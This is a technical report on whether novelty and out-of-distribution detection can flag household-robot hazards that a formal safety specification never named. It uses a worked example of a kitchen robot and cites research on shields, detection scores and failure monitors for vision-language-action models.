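# Whether novelty detection can flag hazards that a robot safety specification never named

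## Background: safety specifications, unnamed hazards and novelty

A safety specification is the written set of conditions that a robot must never violate. Its writers state those conditions in terms of things they have chosen to name, such as people, blades and distances, so it doesn't protect against hazards they left out. Novelty detection is a group of statistical methods for scoring how much a new input differs from past data. It seems like a way to fill the gaps in a specification. The robot would raise an alarm whenever it met something unfamiliar, in the hope that unnamed hazards would look unfamiliar.

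Gaps in safety specifications mattered less for older robots. According to Alexander Robey, a researcher quoted in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, these machines could often just shut down at predefined limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Homes are much less predictable, though few have humanoid robots yet. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes tidying humanoids as prototypes and quotes a Google DeepMind robotics director who expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years.

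In this report's imaginary example home, a robot tidies, loads the dishwasher and fetches things for a family with a toddler and a cat. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as clearing the table after dinner. The robot's specification includes a rule that it must never move a knife blade within one metre of a person.

### How a rule becomes something a machine can check

Engineers first break the rule into atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at any given moment and do not divide into simpler ones. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example. The blade rule needs two: B, "the robot is moving a blade", and P, "a person is within one metre of the blade". In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, the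 rule is

G ¬(B ∧ P)

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". At no moment may B and P both be true.

While the robot works, a labelling function labels each state of the world with the set of propositions that are true in it. Two propositions allow four labels: neither, B alone, P alone, or both. If the robot carries a bread knife to the dishwasher and the toddler wanders over, the labels are {B}, then {B, P}, and the second step breaks the rule. A formula only sorts such sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This one is a *safety* formula because every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing the robot does later can repair it, which is the definition *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses.

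*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers usually produce the propositions in a safety specification. They carry out a hazard analysis, write objectives in ordinary language, then convert each one into a condition that the sensors can check. For example, the objective of not colliding with a human becomes a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle on a laser scanner.

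Product standards also start from lists. The International Organization for Standardization's 2014 standard for personal care robots (ISO, 2014) deals with the significant hazards in its Annex A and covers domestic animals and property where appropriate. A draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO, 2024), has clauses on batteries, robot shape, noise, extreme temperatures, collisions and instability while carrying loads. Its scope clause is primarily about human safety and no longer mentions animals. The revision has since reached its final approval phase, according to ISO. Where its listed measures fall short, the draft calls for a risk assessment of the particular application, but someone still has to think of each hazard the assessment adds.

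### What a shield does

A shield is a component that enforces the specification while the robot runs, blocking or replacing any proposed action that would lead to a violation. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification and a simplified model of how the environment responds to actions. The shield can act before the decision-making program chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by correcting only unsafe choices.

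Looking ahead is the hard part for a shield, which must rule out every state from which a violation has become unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. In the kitchen, the shield must stop the knife while the toddler is still two metres away if the toddler could cover the remaining metre before the arm came to rest. The shield treats the robot's controller as a black box. In the formulation of *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned controllers, it intervenes if and only if a violation would otherwise follow.

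If the sensors report the propositions correctly and the model of the environment holds, the robot is guaranteed not to move a blade near a person, however badly its learned controller behaves.

### Why an unnamed hazard changes nothing

The blade rule protects only people, so it does not cover the cat. Worse, if the robot sets the knife down on a low table, B becomes false because the knife has stopped moving. The rule is then satisfied, even though the toddler can now pick the knife up.

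A shield that works from a labelling function's output cannot make up for a missing proposition. Tumova and colleagues describe states with the same labels as belonging to the same partition of the robot's state space. Let x be the kitchen with an intact battery pack on the counter, and x′ the same kitchen with the pack leaking. If no proposition concerns leaks, then L(x) = L(x′), where L is the labelling function. Every formula built from those propositions has the same truth value in both kitchens, and a shield working from those labels permits the same actions in both, even if a camera records the leak in detail.

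An unnamed hazard is one that no proposition in the specification describes. The shield may still avoid one by chance, as when a rule about keeping clear of obstacles steers the robot around a puddle, but nothing in the specification makes this likely.

*SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household agents in simulation, has the same dependence on a smaller scale. Its builders tag objects and generate safety constraints from the tags. A stove and a washing machine tagged "dangerous appliance" each get their own constraints automatically, but an untagged appliance would get none.

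Some evidence from physical robots suggests that the problem lies in specifying safety rules rather than enforcing them. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, discuss CORE, a navigation system that infers safety rules from camera images. In a small sample of 30 trials on a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Tsai and colleagues argue that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the requirement, based on the evidence available at the time. Their example is a rule against spilling a hot drink that doesn't account for a dog.

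### Hazard, anomaly, novelty, out-of-distribution

Electropedia, an online technical dictionary, reproduces the standard engineering definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013). Its entry for *harm* (2013) covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. For a household, it makes sense to include injury to animals explicitly. Neither definition depends on how common or strange the source is.

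The terminology for novelty is not fully settled. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". More formally, if p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal data at x, the anomalies are all the observations with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some suitably low threshold τ.

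Some researchers divide these further. Where "normal" means cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. Since the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same, Ruff and colleagues use one word for them. "Novelty score" and "anomaly score" likewise name the same thing: a number for how unlike the reference data an input is, where the reference data are the recorded examples that a detector treats as normal. (There are many ways to compute such a number, and they do not all measure the same kind of unlikeness.)

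Anomaly detection tends to treat what it finds as faulty or malicious. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that novelty detection instead treats its finds as valuable material to learn from. Calling something novel does not imply that it is dangerous.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or set of conditions than the reference data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, show that whether an input is OOD depends on what it is compared with. For a self-driving car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the conditions its engineers planned for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the model may still not have learned it.

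Novelty detection is needed because of the closed-world assumption, which is that what a system encounters in use will resemble the data used to build and test it. In robot vision, this often means assuming that every input belongs to one of a fixed set of known categories, as *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes. A robot in a family home will encounter something that violates this assumption within days. A safety specification also rests on a closed-world assumption, that it lists every hazard.

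### The case for a novelty alarm

The strongest case for novelty detection is that designers cannot list every danger in a home, but they can record what is normal there, and a few months of uneventful episodes would supply plenty of data. Ruff and colleagues argue more generally that a complete model of anomalies is hard to learn because they are so diverse, so one models the normal cases instead and treats departures from them as anomalies. They warn that this approach runs into trouble when what is normal changes.

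In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. They trained their detector on successful runs alone because failures may be too diverse to list. Even in the simple task of putting a square on a peg, a single trained controller sometimes dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted in three different ways, or never picked it up. The detector caught failures more accurately and faster than earlier methods.

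*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor built from successful runs and a written description of the task detected over 97% of failures of kinds it had no examples of. One half of the monitor checks whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent from one moment to the next. The other half puts questions about the task's progress to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The 97% figure therefore reflects both halves together, not a novelty score alone.

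These results show that a detector can catch things its designers never listed, but these detectors caught task failures, which are different from harm. A robot can drop a square without hurting anyone, and it can load the dishwasher perfectly while a battery leaks beside it. Even for task failure, *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for general-purpose robots, argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive, since such robots will often meet unseen tasks.

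### Four cases, and how to count them

The difficulty, according to Ferreira and colleagues, is that out-of-distribution data are not always dangerous and in-distribution data are not always safe. An episode can therefore be new or familiar, and dangerous or safe, which gives four cases. The table gives made-up counts for each case across 100 episodes in the example home. It assumes a perfect novelty detector, which raises an alarm in every episode containing something new and in no others. The specification has no proposition about batteries or medicine, so both hazards are unnamed.

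| Case | Example | Episodes | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | The usual plates after dinner | 72 | No |
| New and harmless | A birthday balloon | 18 | Yes |
| New and hazardous | A leaking battery pack | 8 | Yes |
| Familiar and hazardous | Medicine set down within the toddler's reach | 2 | No |

Novelty detection can miss the hazard in the last row. If a parent leaves the bottle on the coffee table most evenings, the reference data will contain the bottle, the table and the toddler together, and the detector will have learned the hazard as normal.

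Five measures describe how well an alarm does, and four of them come straight from the table.

- The base rate is the share of all episodes that contain an unnamed hazard: 10 of 100, or 10%. In a real home it is surely far lower.
- Hazard recall is the share of hazardous episodes in which the alarm sounds: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes in which the alarm sounds: 18 of 90, or 20%.
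- Precision is the share of alarms that a real hazard has raised: 8 of 26, or about 31%.

More than two-thirds of the alarms are therefore false, and a fifth of the hazards go undetected, even though the detector made no mistakes about novelty.

The fifth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), evaluates a detector's scores before anyone sets an alarm threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

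A detector's AUROC depends on which label counts as positive. In the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues describe, the labels are "normal" and "abnormal", so a published AUROC usually measures how well a score separates the unfamiliar from the familiar. The flawless detector gets 1 by that measure. Suppose instead that "hazardous" is the positive label, and that an alarm scores 1 and silence scores 0. The detector flags 80% of hazardous episodes and stays silent on 80% of harmless ones, so a random hazardous episode outscores a random harmless one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and ties with it 32% of the time. Ties count as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If hazards became a hundred times rarer while the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the AUROC would not change, but precision would fall sharply.

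## Choosing a novelty score and knowing what it measures

The perfect novelty detector assumed for the example home does not exist. A real detector computes a score from a camera image, a sensor reading or the robot's planned movements, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most scores belong to one of four families: distance from the reference data, a classifier's uncertainty, likelihood or reconstruction error under a generative model, and disagreement among the robot's proposed actions. Each measures something narrower than novelty, so the choice of score determines which new things the robot will miss.

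### Distance in feature space

Comparing raw pixels works badly because switching on a lamp changes nearly all of them. Detectors usually compare features instead. These are numbers, often several hundred per image, that a neural network computes before producing its final output. Two images count as similar to the network when their features are similar.

The standard distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They took an ordinary image classifier and recorded the features f(x) of its training images. From these they calculated the average features μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together. The matrix holds how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The novelty of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance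 to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ in the middle makes a deviation count for little in directions where the reference data vary a lot, and for much where they hardly vary. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that familiar images score high. Published scores run in both directions, and it is easy to get one backwards.)

Suppose a detector in the example home has just two features, the number of plates and the number of cups on the table. The reference dinners average four of each. Each count has a variance of 4, and the two have a covariance of 3, since more plates usually mean more cups. If a table has a more plates and b more cups than average, inverting the matrix gives

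D² = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7

On Friday there are six plates and six cups, so a = 2, b = 2 and D² = 8/7, or about 1.1. On Saturday there are six plates and two cups, so a = 2, b = −2 and D² = 56/7 = 8. Both tables are the same straight-line distance from the average (√8, about 2.8), but Saturday's scores seven times as high because plate and cup counts usually rise and fall together. Neither table is dangerous. A table with four plates, four cups and a leaking battery pack is dangerous, but it scores 0, the lowest possible value, because the two features only count plates and cups.

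The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, but real features often don't fit these assumptions. A common fix is to scale every feature vector to length one before applying the formula. *MahaVar* (2026), a refinement of the score, builds on this fix.

Nearest-neighbour scores drop the Gaussian assumption. The version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) also scales the features to length one, giving z, and then measures the distance to the k-th closest reference example z₍ₖ₎:

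r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Measuring the distance to the nearest reference example helps when the reference data come in clumps. If the family has only two-plate breakfasts and six-plate dinners, a single Gaussian centred on four plates gives a four-plate lunch the lowest possible novelty score, even though the robot has never seen one. The nearest reference table, however, is 2.8 away before any rescaling. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) point out a drawback in *Act, Think or Abstain*: the search takes longer as the reference set grows, while scoring with a fitted Gaussian takes the same time however much data it was fitted to. Their detector for deciding whether a robot should attempt a task at all uses a mixture of three Gaussians as a compromise.

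Distance scores can do very well on easy comparisons. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested how well distance scores separated those images from photographs of house numbers. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.939. Adding distances from earlier layers of the network and slightly adjusting each input raised this to 0.991. But house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, whereas a household hazard may look much like an ordinary object.

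### When the features leave out the difference

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task only required features that separate cats from vehicles. Dogs share most of those features with cats, and nothing in the training rewarded the network for learning how the two animals differ.

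Larger networks have a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and paired each with three sets of unfamiliar images. For every pair they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. A real detector can't do this, because nobody can label the unfamiliar images in advance. The oracle still confused some of the held-out images, especially in the sets closest to ImageNet. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error, because no formula applied to the features can tell apart two images that have the same ones. That name is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more images. The error falls slowly with scale, and the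 largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on a set of unfamiliar images chosen to be hard.

A second problem is that even when some features capture what is unfamiliar, the distance adds them to hundreds of unrelated features, which can hide the difference. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in feature space and discarded the rest. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the other sets. By the same logic, tuning a detector on leaking batteries could make it worse at detecting frayed cables.

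A novelty score has the same problem as a shield with a missing proposition. If a battery is leaking in one of two kitchens but both have the same labels, the shield treats them the same way. A novelty detector likewise gives them the same score if they have the same features. Engineers can at least read a list of propositions and look for gaps, but they can't check features this way because features have no names.

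Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best novelty scores for a network depend on how its features are arranged, for example how tightly each class clusters. Using eight such measurements and no unfamiliar images, they could predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the ideal choice was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score. Choosing a score this way makes better use of the features a network has learned but cannot add new ones.

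### A classifier's uncertainty

Scores in the second family use the classifier's output. For each class c the network produces a number called a logit, f_c(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the same logits differently. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives it as

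E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T)

where T is an adjustable constant, often 1, and higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The two scores can disagree because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −2.1 and −12.1. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly impossible to separate, and energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

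Both scores measure how sure the classifier is about which known label fits, not whether any of them fits. Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be confident when no label fits and unsure when several do. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Classifiers are also unsure about many ordinary ImageNet photographs, which contain several objects and have more than one correct label. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A robot would probably face the same problem at a kitchen counter, which nearly always holds several objects.

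Maximum softmax probability also performs poorly overall. Li and colleagues tested it with 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

Giving the classifier an extra "anything else" class, with examples to put in it, only helps it reject things that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Designers who use this method therefore need a fairly good idea of the hazard in advance.

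### Likelihood and reconstruction error

A generative model learns the distribution of the reference data without sorting it into classes. The novelty score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to the input. This score most closely matches Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly as an observation with low density under normal data. A related score, reconstruction error, is the difference ‖x − x̂‖² between the original image x and the model's restoration x̂ of a corrupted or compressed version. This score relies on the model restoring familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

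*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports the best-known result against this approach. Models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper's analysis indicates that, for one type of model, this would happen whatever parameter values training produced. The models seem to have captured low-level statistics, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, more than what the pictures showed.

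Newer models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. It often accurately restored noisy photographs of textures absent from its training data, so its error gave no useful warning. The error flagged photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection reasonably well.

A detector needs the probability that an input came from somewhere other than the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), but a generative model provides only the denominator.

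Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data is centred on 0, gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger values higher novelty scores and has an AUROC of 0.92. A more accurate model of the familiar data can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar values. Deliberately choosing a wrong model to improve detection would require knowing where the unfamiliar values will lie.

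### Disagreement among proposed actions

The fourth family scores the robot's planned movements. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, start from random noise and refine it into a plan, so the same image can produce a different plan each time. A detector can draw, say, 32 plans and measure their scatter. Scatter is low if all the plans reach for the plate from the left. If they go in every direction, scatter is high, and the robot may be in a situation its training did not cover. But scatter can also be high because there are two equally good ways around a glass.

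Drawing 32 plans at every step is too slow for real-time use on current VLAs, according to Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*. Their cheaper alternative compares each plan with the one before it. A VLA typically plans H movements, carries out the first R and then plans again, so the last H − R movements of the old plan overlap with the start of the new one. For one coordinate of the robot's hand, the score is

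(1 / (H − R)) Σ_i |old_(R+i) − new_i| / v

where v is the range that the new plan covers over the overlap. Suppose the old plan had the hand at 30, 32 and 34 cm for the next three movements, and the new plan has it at 30, 28 and 26 cm. The differences are 0, 4 and 8 cm, which average 4 cm. The new plan covers a range of 4 cm, so the score is 1. Seligmann and colleagues average the score over three coordinates and smooth it over time, so that one sensible change of plan doesn't set off the alarm.

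This score measures how unsteady the robot's plans are, so a robot that smoothly and consistently wipes a leaking battery with a wet cloth would score close to zero.

### What the detector compares, and with what

The choice of formula can matter less than what goes into it. Li and colleagues give the example of reference data containing 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, but equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that tracks individual breeds will treat any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, while one that tracks only "dog" and "cat" will treat them as equally unusual. Every input differs from the reference data in some way, so someone has to decide which differences count.

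The birthday balloon from the example home shows how far the answer can swing:

| What the detector compares | Reference data | Balloon over the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| A crop showing only the balloon | Objects seen in this home | New |
| A crop showing only the balloon | Objects seen in thousands of homes | Ordinary, since many had birthdays |
| The whole image, averaged | Past dinners in this home | Ordinary, since most of the picture is the usual table |
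| Joint positions and forces | Past dinners in this home | Ordinary, until the string catches on the gripper |
| Planned movements | The robot's previous plan | Ordinary, if the plan stays steady |

Averaging largely explains the result in the third row. If the image is divided into 100 patches, and the balloon fills two patches with a novelty of 10 each while the other 98 score 1, the average is only 1.18, close to that of an ordinary evening, but the maximum is 10. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead scores each location in the image separately, using the average distance to its k nearest reference features, which produces a map of where the novelty is. This makes small hazards easier to catch, but a single odd patch, such as a reflection in a spoon, can also raise an alarm.

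Izzo and colleagues measured the effect of the level directly. Their system decides whether to attempt a task, think further, or decline. They scored it with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of these three groups and averages the results. With a small VLA called SmolVLA, the system scored 84.3% using image features alone, 54.8% using the instruction text alone, and 85.8% using both combined. The low score for text makes sense, since "clear the table" reads the same whatever is on the table. A small network trained on both successful and failed attempts turns the novelty score into a decision, so these figures don't measure the novelty score alone.

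The reference data need as much thought as the level. Many robot detectors use the demonstrations that trained the robot, which usually come from a laboratory. A family's kitchen may be far from all of them on the first day, before anything unusual has happened. Recording uneventful episodes in the home would fix that, but every addition to the reference data also removes future alarms. Lee and colleagues' method lets a builder add a new class without retraining the network, by computing the class's average features and updating the covariance matrix. Balloons could become familiar this way after one birthday, but a leaking battery that someone wrongly labeled harmless would too.

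Finally, the detector needs a time window, because no single image can show that a pan has been on the stove for three hours. Izzo and colleagues score only the first moment of each episode, before the robot moves, so a toddler who walks in halfway through has no effect on the result. They list this as a limitation. A longer window can catch slow changes and ignore brief flickers, but it also delays the alarm.

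### What robot detectors use now

VLA-FAIL is a good example of current practice because it combines a plain novelty score with an action score and reports each separately. The novelty half is a Mahalanobis distance on the last layer of features before the VLA outputs its movements. That layer has a separate feature vector for each of the H planned movements. Seligmann and colleagues compute a mean μ_s and covariance Σ_s for each position s in the plan, using the data on which they fine-tuned the robot, and take the largest distance:

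score(o) = max_s (f*(o)_s − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f*(o)_s − μ_s)

Here o is the robot's current observation, which consists of its camera images, the instruction and the position of its own body. The small term λI makes sure the matrix can be inverted. The star on f* means that the detector computes the features with the same fixed sample of noise every time. A VLA starts each plan from random noise, so its features would otherwise vary even if nothing in the kitchen changed. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either this distance or the plan-consistency score passes its threshold.

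Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, in simulation and in six real-world tasks with roughly 80 attempts each. They measured how well it detected task failure using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Random guessing scores roughly the share of attempts that fail, which was well over half for some of these tasks. Averaging their results over the six real tasks gives the following.

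| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Plan consistency | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The novelty score was the weaker predictor, and adding it to plan consistency slightly lowered the average. Its main benefit was that it tended to detect failures earlier. It also did better when the robot repeated the same useless movement in a loop, which the plan-consistency score rates as steady. Seligmann and colleagues prefer the combination because each score does badly on some tasks.

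Performance varied widely between tasks. With thresholds set from only 20 successful attempts, the distance alone caught 96% of X-VLA's failures in a task with a drawer, but about 1% of π0.5's failures in a kitchen task. Both halves of the detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues say nobody should rely on the detector alone for safety around people.

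The experiments also support the point that features matter more than scoring formulas. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with either of two learned scores that need extra training barely changed the averages, which were 0.92 and 0.90 for X-VLA and 0.73 and 0.76 for π0.5. But switching one of those learned scores from fixed-noise features to ordinary noisy ones lowered its π0.5 result from 0.73 to 0.49. Using one mean and covariance for the whole plan, instead of one per position, lowered X-VLA's kitchen result from 1.00 to 0.67. After about an hour of preparation, the detector adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

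Using the last layer could miss unnamed hazards. By that point the network has mostly organised its features around the next movements, which a leak at the far end of the counter may not affect. Earlier layers may hold more information about the scene. Lee and colleagues found that these layers often gave better detection than the final one in image classifiers, but whether this carries over to leaks and VLAs would need testing.

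Some of the newest detectors train directly on failures. *VLA-Scope* (2026) first checks whether the input is unfamiliar and what kind of change it involves, then separately estimates the risk of task failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a small add-on network that learns from the moments just before each failed attempt went wrong. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected up to 30% more failures early than the strongest learned alternative, and it also predicts which kind of failure is coming. It transfers to unseen tasks to some extent, but it needed 3,180 annotated episodes. Such a detector can learn a kind of failure only after someone has recorded and labeled it, so it still depends on a list of known failures, which novelty detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

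## Estimating how many unfamiliar inputs are harmless

In the made-up counts for the example home, 18 of the 26 episodes that contained something new were harmless. The real proportion matters because it limits how useful even a flawless novelty detector can be. Researchers have mostly measured how often a new input makes a model fail, which is slightly different. That rate varies widely, and there is much less evidence on how often such failures endanger anyone.

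### Novelty, model error and harm

An input can be new, cause the robot's model to produce a wrong output, or be part of a situation that hurts someone, and any of these can happen without the others. A Christmas tree in the corner is new, but the robot can still clear the table as usual. If the robot mistakes a familiar mug for a bowl and puts it on the wrong rack, its model has made an error, but nobody gets hurt. The battery leaking beside a correctly loaded dishwasher is a hazard even though the model has made no error.

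Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate novelty from error formally. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) the correct output. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input is out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong, so scope differs from model to model. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's job is to catch wrong outputs, and that novelty detection is only a stand-in for this. A novelty detector can reject new inputs that the model handles well and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

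The harm an error causes also depends on the rest of the robot and what it is doing. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone. If the drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed, a collision is much less likely than if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

### What a perfect novelty detector would catch

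Guérin and colleagues tested how well novelty indicates error in image classifiers. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets, making 27 datasets. For each collection, three unfamiliar sets showed things the classifier had no label for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar test images, and three contained images altered to fool the classifier. They used two network designs with each dataset, giving 54 tests.

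The researchers already knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the unfamiliar images showed things without a label, any label the classifier chose had to be wrong, so precision for errors was 1. Median recall was still below 0.93, so in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. For altered images, recall was even lower, and precision was lower too because the classifier often labeled them correctly.

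In one of their illustrations, a classifier labelled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its accuracy fell as the researchers brightened the images. Suppose a perfect novelty detector receives equal numbers of original and brightened images and flags every brightened one.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Flagged images that are errors | Errors that the detector flags |
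|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% |

At the mildest brightness level, four out of five alarms would reject a correct answer. Changing only how bright an image must be to count as "new" can raise the share of alarms that reject a wrong answer from 20% to 62%.

The recall figures also depend on the mix of images. Suppose only one image in ten shows something without a label, and the classifier still gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong. Out of 10,000 images, it will make 1,000 errors on new things and 567 on familiar ones. The perfect detector's recall is then only 64%.

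These were fairly small image classifiers from before 2025. The precision of 1 for unlabelled things doesn't carry over to robots, because a classifier with no label for balloons must get a balloon wrong, while a robot can steer around one without knowing what it is.

Two of the paper's practical findings are more likely to apply to home robots. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors, the ones that were best at finding unfamiliar images were not always best at finding errors, so builders should directly test how well a detector finds errors. Removing misclassified images from one detector's reference data raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision. For a home robot, that would mean leaving any episode in which it made a mistake out of the reference data.

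### Robots in deliberately changed scenes

*VLA-Scope* provides a similar measurement for robot actions. It tested OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. It ran 1,400 episodes with a deliberate change, 200 for each of seven kinds of change, including new lighting, reworded instructions and rearranged objects. The robot succeeded in 751 episodes and failed in 649. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 1,400, so 54% of its alarms would have come in episodes where the robot completed its task.

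Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for changed camera positions. All 70 combinations of task and kind of change included both successes and failures, so knowing the kind of change would not be enough to tell whether the robot would fail.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of all seven kinds of change separated changed from unchanged scenes with an AUROC of 0.9454. A nearest-neighbour score that used only normal scenes had an AUROC of 0.8176. The lower figure is the relevant one for unnamed hazards, which have no labelled examples. Even the trained classifier flagged only 61% of changed layouts, compared with 100% of changed camera positions. This weakness matters for a household detector because many hazards in a home are ordinary objects in the wrong place.

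### The share depends on the robot and the changes

The 54% success rate is specific to one model and one way of choosing changes. LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that supplied *VLA-Scope*'s seven kinds of change, has its own set of 10,030 altered episodes covering a wider range of tasks. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenVLA's success rate on that set as only 15.6%. Success also depends on how severe the changes are. For the robot controller in *Leap-VLA* (2026), it fell from 80.4% at the benchmark's mildest level to 53.3% at its hardest.

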